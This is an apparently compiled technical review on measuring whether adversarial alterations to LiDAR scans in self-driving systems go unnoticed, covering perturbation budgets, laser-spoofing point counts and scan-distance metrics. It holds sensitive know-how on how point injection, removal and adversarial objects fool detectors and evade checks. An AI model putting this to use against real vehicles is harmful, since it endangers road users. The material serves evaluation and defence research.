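# Measuring whether adversarial LiDAR scans go undetected: scan-quality metrics, stealth limits and the trade-off with attack strength

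## LiDAR scans and what it means for a change to go unnoticed

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser pulses. A sensor on the roof of a car sends out pulses in many directions, times how long each one takes to come back, and turns those times into a three-dimensional scan of the street. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use these scans to find other road users and to work out their own position. An adversarial LiDAR scan is one that somebody has altered to cause the software to make mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian or placing the car several metres from where it really is.

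Researchers who publish adversarial attacks on LiDAR often claim that the attack does damage and would go unnoticed. The damage is fairly easy to measure, but whether the attack would go unnoticed is harder to test, partly because papers tend not to specify who would have to notice it. What an observer could notice depends on how the sensor produces a scan.

### How a spinning sensor makes a scan

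*CNN-based synthesis of realistic high-resolution LiDAR data* (Triess, Peter and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used design in which a vertical stack of laser modules revolves around an upright axis. Each module, or beam, points at its own fixed angle above or below the horizontal (the elevation). It fires repeatedly as the stack turns, so each firing also has a horizontal angle (the azimuth). For each firing, the sensor records the distance to the first surface the pulse hits (the range). One full turn gives one scan.

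The Velodyne HDL-64E, which appears throughout this literature, has 64 beams. *AdaSplats* (2022), a paper on simulating such sensors, places them between 24.8 degrees below the horizontal and 2 degrees above it, with 2,250 pulses per beam per turn, or 144,000 pulses per turn in total. Geiger, Lenz and Stiller, who recorded the KITTI driving dataset with this sensor, give a rate of about 1.3 million points per second at ten turns per second. That is about 130,000 points per turn, though the KITTI car captured closer to 100,000. By these figures, roughly between a tenth and a third of the pulses produce no point.

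Triess and colleagues explain that a pulse may not return because the surface is too far away, a mirror-like surface deflects it, or the beam points at the sky. Gaps are therefore normal in a genuine scan, and a scan without any would be suspicious.

Software stores a scan in one of two forms. A range image is a grid with one row per beam, one column per azimuth and the measured range in each cell. A point cloud is a list of positions in space. *ALICE-LRI* (Soutullo, Yermo and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion for an ideal sensor, where a point at range r, elevation φ and azimuth θ has coordinates x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ and z = r sin φ. The table below shows six neighbouring firings from an invented scan in both forms, with all distances in metres.

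| | Azimuth 0° | Azimuth 1° | Azimuth 2° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation 0° | 30.0 → (30.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 12.0 → (12.00, 0.21, 0.00) | no return |
| Elevation −5° | 20.0 → (19.92, 0.00, −1.74) | 12.0 → (11.95, 0.21, −1.05) | 20.0 → (19.91, 0.70, −1.74) |

The six cells with their ranges are the range image, and the five triples are the point cloud. The middle column shows a post 12 metres away. The ground and the wall behind the post do not appear in the scan because of occlusion, which happens because each pulse stops at the first thing it meets.

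On real sensors, projecting the points back onto a regular grid can lose some of them. The beams start from slightly different places, and the factory calibration builds these offsets into the coordinates, so some cells receive two points and others none. Soutullo and colleagues estimate the beam geometry from the points themselves and lose no points on the whole of KITTI, but cruder methods are common. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) keeps only the nearest return when several points share a ray. *DSLR* (2021) averages a scan of about 130,000 points into a grid of 64 by 512 cells, which leaves at most 32,768. If an altered scan comes from such a grid, the genuine scan has to go through the same conversion before the two are compared. Otherwise, the evaluator would mostly be detecting the conversion.

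Occlusion also means that a return carries more information than a position. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019), in *What You See is What You Get*, call a LiDAR sweep "2.5D" because the space between the sensor and the point must be empty, and whatever lies behind the point is unknown. A bare list of coordinates loses that information unless the software retraces the rays from the sensor's position. According to *SSC-Priors* (2026), treating LiDAR points as an unordered set is still common practice. Occlusion constrains anyone altering a scan, because each firing direction holds one range or none. A false point in front of a wall has to replace the wall's return, and one behind the wall should not exist.

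### What driving software does with a scan

Object detectors find cars, cyclists and pedestrians and put a three-dimensional box around each. Hu and colleagues describe a typical detector, which lays boxes of standard sizes over a bird's-eye grid of the scene. For each box, a neural network outputs a confidence score and corrections to the box's position and size. An attacker tries to lower the score of a real object, shift its box, or produce a high score where there is no object.

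Semantic segmentation gives every point a label. Triess and colleagues use 13 classes, including road, person, car and building. The rest of the system uses the labels to determine where the car can drive and what is in the way. Many segmentation networks work on the range image because they can process a grid much like a photograph.

Tracking follows one object through successive scans. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024), the tracker receives a box around the object in the first scan. In each later scan, it produces candidate boxes with confidence scores and keeps the one with the highest score. It succeeds in a scan if that box overlaps the true one by more than a set threshold. An attack is designed to make the tracker lose the object.

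SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) estimates the vehicle's path and builds a map from the same scans. Its basic step is scan matching, in which the software looks for the movement that best aligns the newest scan with the previous one or with the map so far. A standard procedure, iterative closest point, pairs each new point with the nearest point in the map, computes the rotation and shift that bring the pairs closest together, and repeats this with new pairs until the result stops changing much. The procedure works best on stationary objects. Points on moving cars cause errors in the match, so some systems filter them out before building the map.

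Every match has a small error, and the errors add up, so the estimated path slowly drifts from the true one. Loop closure corrects the drift. When the vehicle returns to a place it has already mapped, the software recognises it, measures how far the estimated path has drifted, and spreads the correction back along the route. This can also undo some of the damage from an attack. *SLACK* (Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2025) is the main published attempt to attack LiDAR SLAM by adding points that resemble moving objects. It reports that the attack had no effect on sequences with several loop closures and suggests that the closures may have cancelled the error.

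### Ways of altering a scan

There are four basic kinds of change, and an attack may combine them:

- moving points, where each point shifts by a small offset and the number of points stays the same
- adding points, so that an object appears where there is none or a surface appears to be in the wrong place
- removing points, usually those that matter most to the target's output
- regenerating the whole scan, where a neural network compresses the original and produces a new scan from the compressed version.

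*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing detection and segmentation models, includes attacks that move, add and remove points. Kumar and colleagues describe their attack as point injection, and it does aim to make false points appear, but it uses a network that regenerates every range in the scan. Parts of the street that the attack does not target can therefore change slightly too, and an observer might notice those small errors rather than the false points.

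An attacker with access to the vehicle's software can make any of these changes, but an attacker without that access has fewer options. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of LiDAR attacks, models a roadside device that fires laser signals in time with the sensor to add or remove points. *OBJVanish* (2025) uses specially shaped objects placed in the scene. These objects change the scene itself, and the sensor still measures it accurately, so a check for tampering with the scan would find nothing.

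Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's structure and trained weights, and can compute the gradient, which is how the network's error would change if each point moved slightly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Tian and colleagues work around this limit by building the attack on a substitute model and hoping it also works on the real one. These terms normally describe access to the target, not to whatever might catch the attack. An attacker may know everything about a detection network and nothing about the tamper detector that runs beside it, so an evaluation should state what the attacker knows about each.

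### Unnoticed by whom

Calling an attack "undetectable" is meaningful only if we specify the observer, meaning the person or program that might notice the change. An observer who compares the altered scan with the original number by number will catch every alteration, while one who never examines the scans will catch none.

The loose usage seems to come from research on photographs, where an imperceptible change is one that a person viewing the picture would miss. Nobody in a moving car looks at the LiDAR scan, and papers on LiDAR mostly use the same vocabulary for a distance between scans. Tian and colleagues measure imperceptibility by how far the altered points lie from the original ones, and Gkillas and colleagues measure what they call "geometric perceptibility" in a similar way. Such distances are useful for limiting the size of a change, but calculating them requires the original scan.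 A defender normally does not have that scan, so these distances do not measure what any observer on the road could notice.

For some purposes, a person looking at a rendering is still a reasonable observer, such as an engineer reviewing recorded data after an accident. Triess and colleagues show what a proper test involves, although their scans came from networks that double a sensor's resolution, not from an attack. They asked 30 LiDAR experts to rate nine versions of each of ten scenes, including the genuine scan, from one to five in random order. They chose experts because laypeople could not judge the scans reliably. The ratings did not follow the scans' distance from the genuine ones. One network's scans were wrong by 3.05 metres on average, yet the experts rated them almost as highly as genuine scans. Another network's average error was only 0.68 metres, but its scans did not pass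 for real recordings. If this carries over to attacks, a small distance is poor evidence that a person would be fooled. Kumar and colleagues write that it is "impossible to identify the attacked LiDAR", but they support this with pictures and a video and describe no test with viewers.

A program can check a scan automatically by computing a quality score from it, without needing the original. Kumar and colleagues use a neural network that estimates how much noise a scan contains, on the assumption that moving objects count as noise. A good score means that the scan resembles what this network learned to treat as clean, but a different network might give the same scan a poor score.

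A tamper detector is a program built only to separate altered scans from genuine ones. It is the most demanding automatic observer, provided that its builders anticipated the kind of attack used and that it does not flag too many genuine scans.

The attacked system can also detect a change, because it contains checks that were not designed with attackers in mind. It may discard points on moving objects, reject a scan that fits the map badly, or detect at a loop closure that its estimated path must be wrong. Some sensors provide data that helps with this. *RangeDet* (2021) mentions that the Waymo driving dataset records how much each returning pulse has stretched, which helps identify spurious objects.

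These observers can reach different conclusions about the same scan. Developers of detectors often paste objects from one scan into another to get more training data, and Hu and colleagues show a case where a pasted trailer ends up behind a wall that should hide it. A detector that works from a plain list of points has little basis for rejecting the trailer, which has the right shape and size. A program that traces the rays finds the fault because the pulses would have had to pass through the wall. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) exploits the same weakness. It takes the few points that a distant or half-hidden car would produce and places them close in front of the victim, where the detector reports a car. A real, unobstructed car at that distance would return far more points.

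### Stealth and effect

An evaluation therefore has to report both stealth and effect. Stealth is the degree to which a specified observer fails to tell the altered scan from a genuine one. Effect is the damage to the system's output, such as missed objects or error in the estimated path. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since an unaltered scan has perfect stealth and deleting every point makes any detector miss every object.

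*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) added false points to real scans without tailoring them to the target, the driving software Baidu Apollo. None of the variations it tested, including 100 random patterns a few metres from the car, produced a false obstacle. Even a good stealth score for those scans would therefore be of little interest.

Two attacks can also rank differently depending on whether they are compared by how little they change the scan or by how much they reduce the detector's accuracy. Gkillas and colleagues tested the PointPillars detector on KITTI. When they added 300 points under their tightest limit, the measured distance from the original scan was very small and the detector kept 88% of its accuracy. When they moved existing points by up to 10 centimetres, that distance was about 90 times larger and the detector kept 11% of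 its accuracy.

The stealth and damage figures must also come from the same scans. Most attacks have an adjustable strength, and a paper could measure stealth at low strength and damage at high strength. Each result would be correct, but no single attack would have achieved both.

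## Setting limits on what the test may change

Evaluators usually control an attack's strength with a perturbation budget, a limit set in advance on how far points may move, how many may change, or which ones. A budget lets them compare attacks on equal terms, or compare two detectors under the same attack. Researchers also tend to treat a small budget as evidence that nobody would notice the attack, which is a much stronger claim than that the comparison is fair.

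### Hard limits and penalties

Most attacks on neural networks are searches for a damaging input, guided by the network's loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct answer. Researchers keep changes to the input small by either forbidding large ones or penalising them.

Gkillas and colleagues forbid them. When their attack on object detectors moves existing points, it solves this problem:

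maximise L(f(P + δ), y), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point i

Here P is the scan, δᵢ is the offset added to point i, f is the detector, y is the set of correct boxes, L is the loss and ε is the budget. The search moves the points in small steps that raise the loss. If a step takes a point further than ε from its starting position, the search moves it back to the limit. Every point in the scan can still move at once, and the detector may not make a mistake.

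The alternative is to add the distance to the quantity that the search minimises:

minimise L_attack(P′) + λ D(P′, P)

P′ is the altered scan, and L_attack is low when the victim is wrong. D is a distance between the two scans, such as the Chamfer distance (based on the average gap between nearest neighbours) or the Hausdorff distance (the largest such gap). The weight λ sets how heavily distance is penalised. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) uses an equivalent form with the signs reversed. Penalising distance guarantees neither a maximum distance nor a successful attack. With the same λ, one altered scan may end up close to its original and another far from it.

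The table shows how increasing the penalty weight on moving points changed the results in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*. The attack targeted PointRCNN, a detector with an average precision (AP, a detection score out of 100) of 47.44 for the easiest cars in unaltered scans.

| Weight λ | Change in the points, relative to no penalty | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
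| 0 | 100% | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 52% | 5.66 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21.84 |
| 1 | 3% | 23.65 |

A weight of 0.01 roughly halved the change but left the attack almost as damaging. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the remaining change by more than half, but the detector recovered less than two points. A paper that reported only one of these rows could make the attack look very damaging or very subtle.

The weight λ also means little outside the paper that uses it, because it depends on the units of the loss and the distance. Liu and colleagues search for a suitable value rather than using one weight throughout. An evaluator should therefore report the distances the attack reached, since a reader cannot work them out from λ.

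Some attacks combine the two approaches. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cap the largest shift and add a weighted Chamfer penalty, because they do not think the cap alone can guarantee that a change is imperceptible. They studied single-object classification, but the concern applies at least as much to a street scene. A cap can also be too loose to matter. Liu and colleagues scale each object to fit in a sphere of radius 1 and let each coordinate of a point shift by up to 1. A point could therefore move by the radius of the whole object, so in practice it is mostly their penalty that limits the change.

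### What the limit applies to

A limit on displacement per point is the easiest to state and reproduce, and it has a physical unit. However, "10 centimetres" is ambiguous. It can limit the length of the offset, which keeps the point within a ball of that radius, or each coordinate separately, which keeps the point within a cube and lets it move about 17 centimetres towards a corner.

Other budgets limit the combined size of all the changes, which allows a few large shifts if the rest are small. Gkillas and colleagues use both kinds to attack segmentation networks that take range images. One of their images has 64 by 1,024 cells, so a combined limit of 9 allows a change of about 0.035 in every cell, or a change of 9 in a single cell and none elsewhere. Their largest per-cell limit allows a change of up to 0.5 in every cell, so a reader who saw only the numbers 9 and 0.5 would probably misjudge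 which limit is stricter.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary preprocessing, such as removing outlying points, easily destroys small shifts spread over every point. A tight limit on changes may therefore make an attack harder to see but also easier to erase by accident, so the test should include whatever cleaning the real system does.

A limit on the number of points suits attacks that add or remove them, and evaluators can compare it with the number that real equipment can add or remove. Gkillas and colleagues add 300 points in one test and remove between 0.5% and 1.5% of the scan in another. *LiDAttack* (2024) reports a high success rate against three detectors with 10 altered points, and nearly 100% with about 40.

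But a count does not show where the points are. Removing 1.5% of a KITTI scan of about 100,000 points takes out about 1,500. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues note in *AE-Morpher* that a car typically produces hundreds or thousands of points, so removing 1,500 could be enough to delete a car completely.

A test can limit changes to one region of the scan. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) changes only the points on objects that the detector has already found, and only a set share of the points on each. It leaves an object unchanged if that share comes to less than one point, so a share of 1% would exclude any object with fewer than 100 points. In their black-box test, Gkillas and colleagues place 20 points within half a metre of the target's box. Regional limits match what an attacker usually wants and leave the rest of the scan unaltered. But they also concentrate the change, which may make it easier to spot for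 an observer who examines that object.

A limit on direction can keep each point on its original laser ray, so that only its range can change. If firing i has direction uᵢ and measured range rᵢ, changing the range by δᵢ gives the point (rᵢ + δᵢ)uᵢ. This fits how the sensor works, because it measures only range. An ordinary coordinate budget also lets points move sideways. With 2,250 firings per turn, neighbouring firings are about 3 centimetres apart at a range of 10 metres. A sideways shift of 10 centimetres would move a point past three neighbouring rays, which could leave one cell with two points and another with none.

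*ATLAS* applies a similar constraint to added points. It sorts real and false points into 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beams, then enforces occlusion along each ray, although in 1% of cases it keeps the nearest real point behind a false one as a second echo. Real attacks may be less restricted. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that remove an object by moving its points far into the distance.

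A bound on a range image keeps each point on its original laser ray, as long as the attack changes only the ranges. Empty cells need a separate rule, because changing one would create a point where the sensor recorded no return. The bound also needs a stated unit. A budget of 0.5 means half a metre if the image holds ranges in metres, but networks often receive rescaled values, and the budget must then be converted back to metres before anyone can judge it.

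### How the budget compares with the sensor's own error

Gkillas and colleagues use displacement budgets of 5, 7 and 10 centimetres. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) also sets its maximum at 10 centimetres, to prevent what it calls unrealistic deformations. That limit is based on a judgement about the shape of objects, not on whether the sensor itself could have produced an error that large.

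Geiger and colleagues list a distance accuracy of 2 centimetres for the Velodyne HDL-64E, so the usual budgets of 5 to 10 centimetres are 2.5 to 5 times the sensor's stated error. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, about one genuine point in 80 would be wrong by more than 5 centimetres, and fewer than one in a million by more than 10. Real errors are probably less regular, particularly at the edges of objects. Even so, a scan with a large share of its points moved by 10 centimetres would look unusually rough on any flat wall or road, and an observer could see that without having the original.

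A budget of about 2 centimetres is easier to defend because the sensor could plausibly have made any one of the shifts by itself. The scan as a whole might still be detected. If an attack adds independent shifts of 2 centimetres to independent errors of 2 centimetres, the combined spread is about 2.8 centimetres. Nobody could identify a single altered point from that increase, but a program that measured thousands of points on a flat wall might well detect it. The comparison with sensor error also applies only to shifts along the ray, because distance accuracy does not describe sideways error.

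An evaluator should test random changes under the same budget as the attack, so that readers can see how much of the damage comes from the attack's design. In the trajectory paper, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the points reduced PointRCNN's AP from 47.44 to 30.09, while an attack using carefully chosen shifts of up to 10 centimetres reduced it to 16.42. The comparison is not exact, because the noise had no upper limit and many of its shifts were probably larger than the attack's. But it suggests that changes of this size disturb the detector even when they are random.

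### How many false points real equipment has produced

Budgets on added points can be based on spoofing experiments, in which researchers fire laser pulses at a real sensor from outside. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces the published limits. An experiment in 2017 that timed its pulses to match the sensor's scanning produced about 10 false points. For *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the paper gives 60 in its text but about 20 in one of its figures. For *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, it gives 200, while *ATLAS* gives 140. These discrepancies matter if an evaluator takes a budget from a later paper's summary.

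The figure of 200 was the standard assumption for several years. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then used improved equipment to produce more than 6,000 points. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes what appears to be the same result as control over 99% of the points in an 83-degree sector, or about 7,000 points. *ATLAS* also cites 4,200 points for an attack called PLA-LiDAR and 16,000 for PhantomLiDAR, which uses electromagnetic interference instead of laser light.

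These totals came from particular sensors and conditions. Many attacks assume that attackers can place points in a chosen pattern, such as the back of a car. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine sensors and found this feasible on only one, the Velodyne VLP-16, which earlier spoofing research had used almost exclusively. Newer sensors may randomize the timing of their pulses, which defeats injection methods that depend on predicting that timing. A budget based on VLP-16 results therefore provides weak support for claims about other sensors.

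The target's movement also matters. Most earlier experiments used stationary or very slow targets, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues placed at least 1,000 false points in the scans of a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. They also removed at least 96% of the points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on three commercial sensors.

*ATLAS* uses such results to set its difficulty levels. Easy tests add 100 to 200 points, medium tests 300 to 500 and hard tests 500 to 1,000. Its removal tests cover sectors 10 to 60 degrees wide and delete at least 90% of the points in them when the simulated attack fires. The 300 points that Gkillas and colleagues add would fall in the medium range, but their search chooses positions by the effect on the detector and does not check whether a sensor could record points there, so the attack may not be physically possible.

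Hardware limits also become less useful as a stand-in for stealth as equipment improves. A limit of 200 points kept the change small. A change of several thousand points, or a 60-degree sector with almost nothing in it, may be feasible with real equipment and still be obvious to anyone who looks at the scan.

### Small errors in the vehicle's path

Coordinate budgets treat a scan as a fixed set of positions, but the software has usually adjusted those positions before the detector receives them. The car moves while a spinning sensor completes each turn. At 30 metres per second and 20 turns per second, the car travels 1.5 metres during one scan. To correct the resulting distortion, the software estimates where the car was at each moment and shifts the points accordingly, which is called motion compensation. An error in the estimated path therefore becomes an error in the scan.

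The trajectory paper studies attacks that create such errors through false satellite-navigation signals. It simulates them by changing the estimated position by up to 10 centimetres. Points recorded at about the same moment then move together. In one version, the error follows a smooth curve over time, so neighbouring parts of the scan move by nearly the same amount and surfaces keep their shape. This version reduced PointRCNN's AP to 12.51, compared with 16.42 for the attack that moved points individually under the same limit.

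A displacement budget treats these two attacks as equally large, although an observer who checks whether walls are flat would probably find the individual shifts much sooner. Where the budget is applied matters even more. The path attack doesn't change the sensor's measured ranges, so a budget on the uncorrected range image would record no change. A limit on the path can also allow large shifts in the scan. The paper limits changes in orientation to 0.01. If that is in radians, it could move a point 50 metres away by about half a metre.

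The simulation probably makes the attack look easier than it would be on the road. The dataset is labeled only twice a second, so the paper treats each scan as lasting half a second, although the sensor actually takes a twentieth of a second. To distort a real scan the same way, the path error would have to change ten times as fast.

### When the sensor records something else

With adversarial objects, the budget may apply to a scan that the sensor never records. Researchers typically optimise the points on the object's surface on a computer and then build the object. Zhu and colleagues found that the scan of the finished object often differs from the intended one, because the laser beams mostly hit the surface between the designed points. At an angular spacing of 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points are 17.5 centimetres apart at a range of 50 metres. A bump smaller than that can fall between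 beams, and a slight movement of the car changes which parts of the object the sensor records.

The researchers tested this with 200 objects for each of two detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. In the digital calculation, every object hid a car from its detector at 15 metres. In a driving simulator that modelled the sensor, only 46% of the same objects still worked against PointPillars and 58% against PointRCNN. At 16 metres, the shares fell to 34.5% and 44.5%. After the researchers redesigned the objects so that the beams captured their shape more reliably, the shares at 15 metres rose to 84% and 80%.

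In these tests, any distance or budget calculated from the designed points would have described the wrong scan, so evaluators need to measure both the change and the damage on what the sensor captures. They may also need to limit how visible the object is, because a driver behind the car could see it even if the shifts in its points are small. Zhu and colleagues measure its visible area, which was about 2.4 to 3.5 square metres for the original designs in their driving tests. The redesign reduced this to roughly 0.7 to 1 square metre, which is still large for something on the back of a car.

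Even when an evaluator applies a hard limit to the right scan, the search forces every result to meet that limit, including results that an observer would detect immediately. Meeting the limit is therefore an assumption of the test and is not evidence of stealth.

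## Measuring how far the altered scan lies from the original

A budget limits how large a change may be, but an attack may use only part of the budget or concentrate most of the change in a few points. Evaluators therefore also measure how far the altered scan lies from the original. Papers on point clouds mostly report the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance or both, often as evidence of stealth. For example, in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call their altered objects "highly imperceptible" based on these two distances, the total size of the shifts and some pictures.

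Much of this research uses single objects such as chairs and bottles, each with 1,024 points. A street scan has about a hundred times as many points, and the same attack can produce a very different distance value on it.

### Three distances between point clouds

The original scan P has n points, and the altered scan P′ has n′ points. d(p, P′) is the distance from a point p in P to its nearest neighbour in P′, and d(p′, P) is the distance from a point p′ in P′ to its nearest neighbour in P.

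The Chamfer distance (CD) averages these distances in each direction and adds the two averages:

CD(P, P′) = (1/n) Σ d(p, P′) + (1/n′) Σ d(p′, P)

The Hausdorff distance (HD) is the largest of them:

HD(P, P′) = max { max d(p, P′), max d(p′, P) }

The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) pairs every point in one scan with a different point in the other. Of all possible pairings φ, it takes the one with the smallest total distance:

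EMD(P, P′) = min over φ of Σ ‖p − φ(p)‖

CD and HD allow many points to share one nearest neighbour, whereas EMD pairs each point with a different point in the other scan. Suppose an attack moves most of the points on the left half of a wall to the right half, leaving enough behind to cover the left half thinly. Every point in either scan still has a close neighbour in the other, so CD and HD stay small. EMD is large because the surplus points on the right must be paired with points on the left half of the original wall.

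Papers define Chamfer distance (CD) and Hausdorff distance (HD) differently. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, square each distance before averaging, and measure CD in both directions but HD only from the altered cloud to the original. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Eidos*, also square the distances, but measure both CD and HD only from the altered cloud to the original. Other versions sum the distances instead of averaging them.

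Xiang and colleagues measure these two distances in only one direction because they use them for attacks that add points. Every original point is still there, so the reverse distances are all zero. The same formula doesn't work for attacks that remove points. Every remaining point coincides with an original one, so both distances are zero even if the attack has deleted every point on a car.

The measured distance also depends on the scan's scale. Papers usually shrink single objects to a radius of 1. Doing the same to a scan that reaches 50 metres would divide plain distances by 50 and squared distances by 2,500.

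Even two papers that test the same attack can report different distances. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both ran GeoA³, an attack by Wen and colleagues, against PointNet, an early network for classifying point clouds. Both used objects from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of everyday things. Zhang and colleagues report a CD of 0.00048 and an HD of 0.0073, while Chen and colleagues report 0.00066 and 0.0056. A difference in scale cannot fully explain this, because Zhang and colleagues' CD is lower but their HD is higher. Comparing two attacks requires results from a single test with a stated formula.

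### A worked example on a street scan

One attack on a scan of 100,000 points might add 300 false points, each 0.3 metres from the nearest original point. Another might move every point by 2 centimetres.

When the attack adds points, the original ones stay where they were, so the first average in the CD is zero. The second is 300 × 0.3 / 100,300, or about 0.0009 metres. When the attack moves every point by 2 centimetres, each point's nearest neighbour in the other scan is at most 2 centimetres away, so each average is at most 0.02 metres. Both averages equal 0.02 metres if the points are more than 4 centimetres apart. If they are closer together, a shifted point may land nearer to a neighbour's old position than to its own, which makes the CD somewhat lower.

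| | Adding 300 points | Moving every point 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| CD, plain distances, averaged | 0.0009 m | at most 0.04 m |
| CD, squared distances, averaged | 0.00027 m² | at most 0.0008 m² |
| CD, plain distances, summed | 90 m | at most 4,000 m |
| HD, plain distance | 0.3 m | at most 0.02 m |

Moving every point produces a CD up to about 45 times as large as adding 300 points does, but an HD at least 15 times smaller. Reporting only one of the two distances could therefore make either attack look like the subtler one.

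Squaring gives more weight to points far from their nearest neighbours, which reduces the gap in CD from a factor of 45 to a factor of 3. It can also reverse the order. If the false points were 0.6 metres from their neighbours instead of 0.3, the plain CD would be 0.0018 metres, still far below 0.04, but the squared CD would be about 0.0011, above 0.0008.

Judging whether these changes are large or small for a LiDAR sensor requires a baseline, such as the distance between two genuine scans from a parked car. If each range has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the two scans differ by about 2.3 centimetres per point on average. The CD between them could then reach 0.045 metres, fifty times the value for the 300 false points. The HD is probably large as well, because a pulse at the edge of an object may hit the object in one scan and the wall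 behind it in the next. Evaluators could measure both distances on pairs of genuine scans and report them beside the values for the attack.

### What the distances leave out

The CD in the example is low because it averages 300 false points with 100,000 unchanged ones. This dilution affects most realistic attacks, since an attacker who wants to create a false car only needs to change a small part of the scan. Measuring the CD only around the change avoids the dilution. In a region with 2,000 original points, the same 300 false points give a CD of about 0.039 metres, almost the same as moving every point by 2 centimetres.

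HD has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a single point. One stray point 0.3 metres from its neighbours gives the same HD as 300 points in the shape of a car. Some evaluators might prefer a high percentile of the nearest-neighbour distances, but the result depends on the percentile they choose. The false points make up 0.3% of the altered scan, so the 99th percentile is zero and the 99.9th is 0.3 metres.

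Xiang and colleagues also count the points that lie further than a threshold from the original object. A reader would learn more from counts at a few thresholds than from either CD or HD. In the example, adding points gives a count of 300 at both 1 and 5 centimetres, while moving every point gives up to 100,000 at 1 centimetre and none at 5.

EMD handles changes in density better, but it is hard to apply to a whole scan. Matching two scans of 100,000 points each involves 10 billion possible pairs. The running time of the standard exact method grows with the cube of the number of points, so matching full scans would take nearly a million times as long as matching objects with 1,024 points. Approximate methods are faster, but an evaluator who uses one also has to state the approximation.

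A one-to-one pairing also requires both scans to have the same number of points, so it doesn't work when an attack changes that number by adding or removing points. An evaluator could sample 1,024 points at random from each scan, but the sample would include only three of the 300 false points on average. A more general form of EMD allows unequal numbers by giving each scan a total weight of 1 and letting points split their weight. However, the weight for the false points then comes from all over the scan. If the other points lie 20 metres from the false car on average, the result is about 0.06 metres, and it depends mostly on where the car stands rather than on how far its points lie from the nearest surface.

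None of the three formulas accounts for laser beams or occlusion. A point 0.3 metres behind a wall adds as much to the CD as a point 0.3 metres in front of it, although the sensor could not have recorded the one behind. An impossible scan can even have a lower CD than a possible one. A false point in front of the wall should replace the wall's own return, but the original wall point then has no exact match, so the CD is higher than if the attack had left both points on the same ray.

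### Measuring changes to the surface

The choice of distance also affects what an altered object looks like. Xiang and colleagues ran their point-adding attack on PointNet twice, once with a penalty on HD and once with a penalty on CD. Both versions succeeded every time. With the HD penalty, the attack added 88 points on average, and they stayed fairly close to the object. With the CD penalty, it added only 51, but the outliers were more obvious in the pictures. This fits the formulas, since CD is an average that can stay low despite a few distant points, while HD is a maximum that doesn't rise as more nearby points are added. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the two.

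Wen and colleagues argue that this would not be enough. A photograph has texture and shading that can hide small errors, but a point cloud has neither, so people judge its shape mainly from depth and outline. They would notice a spiky surface even if every point were close to its original position. Xiang and colleagues called the objects from another of their attacks, which moves existing points, "nearly indistinguishable" from the originals, but Wen and colleagues found the manipulation easy to see in results from the same method.

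Suppose one attack moves every point on a flat wall 2 centimetres forward, and another moves each point 2 centimetres forward or backward at random. The Chamfer distance (CD) and Hausdorff distance (HD) are practically the same for both attacks, but only the second makes the wall rough.

To capture this, Wen and colleagues compare how curved the surface is around each point before and after the attack. For a point p with k nearest neighbours q, they calculate

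κ(p) = (1/k) Σ |⟨(q − p)/‖q − p‖, n⟩|

Here n is the normal, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the surface at p, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The method uses 16 neighbours and finds the normal by fitting a plane to them. Each term is 0 if the neighbour lies in the plane through p perpendicular to n, and 1 if it lies straight above or below p. The final measure is the mean squared difference in κ between each altered point and its nearest original point.

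On a flat wall, κ is 0. If one point moves 2 centimetres off the wall and its neighbours are 5 centimetres away, its κ rises to about 0.37. If the whole wall moves forward by 2 centimetres, κ stays at 0.

GeoA³ penalises CD, HD and the curvature difference together. Wen and colleagues removed one penalty at a time and then ran a standard cleaning step that deletes the most isolated points. After it had deleted 1% of the points, 83% of the attacks with all three penalties still worked, compared with 82% without the CD penalty, 54% without the curvature penalty and 25% without the HD penalty. Attacks without the HD or curvature penalty relied more on a few stray points, which the cleaning removed. Removing the CD penalty made almost no difference, so a low CD is poor evidence that an attack has left no stray points.

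The curvature measure would need some adjustment for LiDAR. With a sensor like the Velodyne HDL-64E, neighbouring points from the same beam are about 6 centimetres apart at a range of 20 metres. On a flat road at that range, the next beam lands more than a metre away. The 16 nearest neighbours therefore all come from one beam and lie almost on a straight line. Many planes fit a line equally well, so the normal is nearly arbitrary. Choosing neighbours from adjacent rows of the range image should help.

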